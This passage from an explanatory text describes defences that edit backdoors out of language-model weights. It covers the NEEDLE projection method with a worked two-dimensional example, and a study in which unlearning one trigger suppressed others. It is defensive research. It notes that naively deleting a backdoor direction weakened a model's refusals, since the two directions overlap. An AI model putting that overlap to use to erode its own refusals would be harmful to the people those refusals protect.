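If the provider knows the trigger, it can edit the backdoor out of the weights. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare the model's hidden states with and without the trigger to find a backdoor direction b. Deleting this direction from the weights of Qwen3 4B made the model answer more harmful requests, because b overlapped with the directions that control refusal. Their method, NEEDLE, therefore protects four refusal directions, which form the columns of a matrix R:

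W′ = W − u · (bᵀW) / ‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ) · b

u is the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions. Moving the weights only along u removes the backdoor signal and leaves the refusal signal unchanged.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose refusal is the direction (1, 0), the backdoor direction b is (0.6, 0.8), and a column of W is (2, 1). The column's backdoor signal is 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2. Deleting b directly changes the column to (0.8, −0.6), which removes the backdoor signal but cuts the refusal signal from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE instead moves the original column along u = (0, 0.8) to (2, −1.5), which also removes the backdoor signal but keeps the refusal signal at 2.

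Kim and colleagues report that NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they compared, and a rate of 0% on backdoors that insert malicious code. It needs no poisoned training data and no clean copy of the model, but someone has to find the trigger first. Other defences work without the trigger, but their success varies between models and attacks.

Removing a known backdoor may also help against unknown ones. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied models from three families with several backdoors planted during pre-training or continued pre-training. Training a model to ignore one trigger sometimes suppressed others that the training had not targeted. They suggest that a defender could plant a backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of also removing an attacker's backdoor. Because Kim and colleagues found that backdoor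 and refusal directions overlap, the defender should also check afterwards that the model still refuses ordinary harmful requests.
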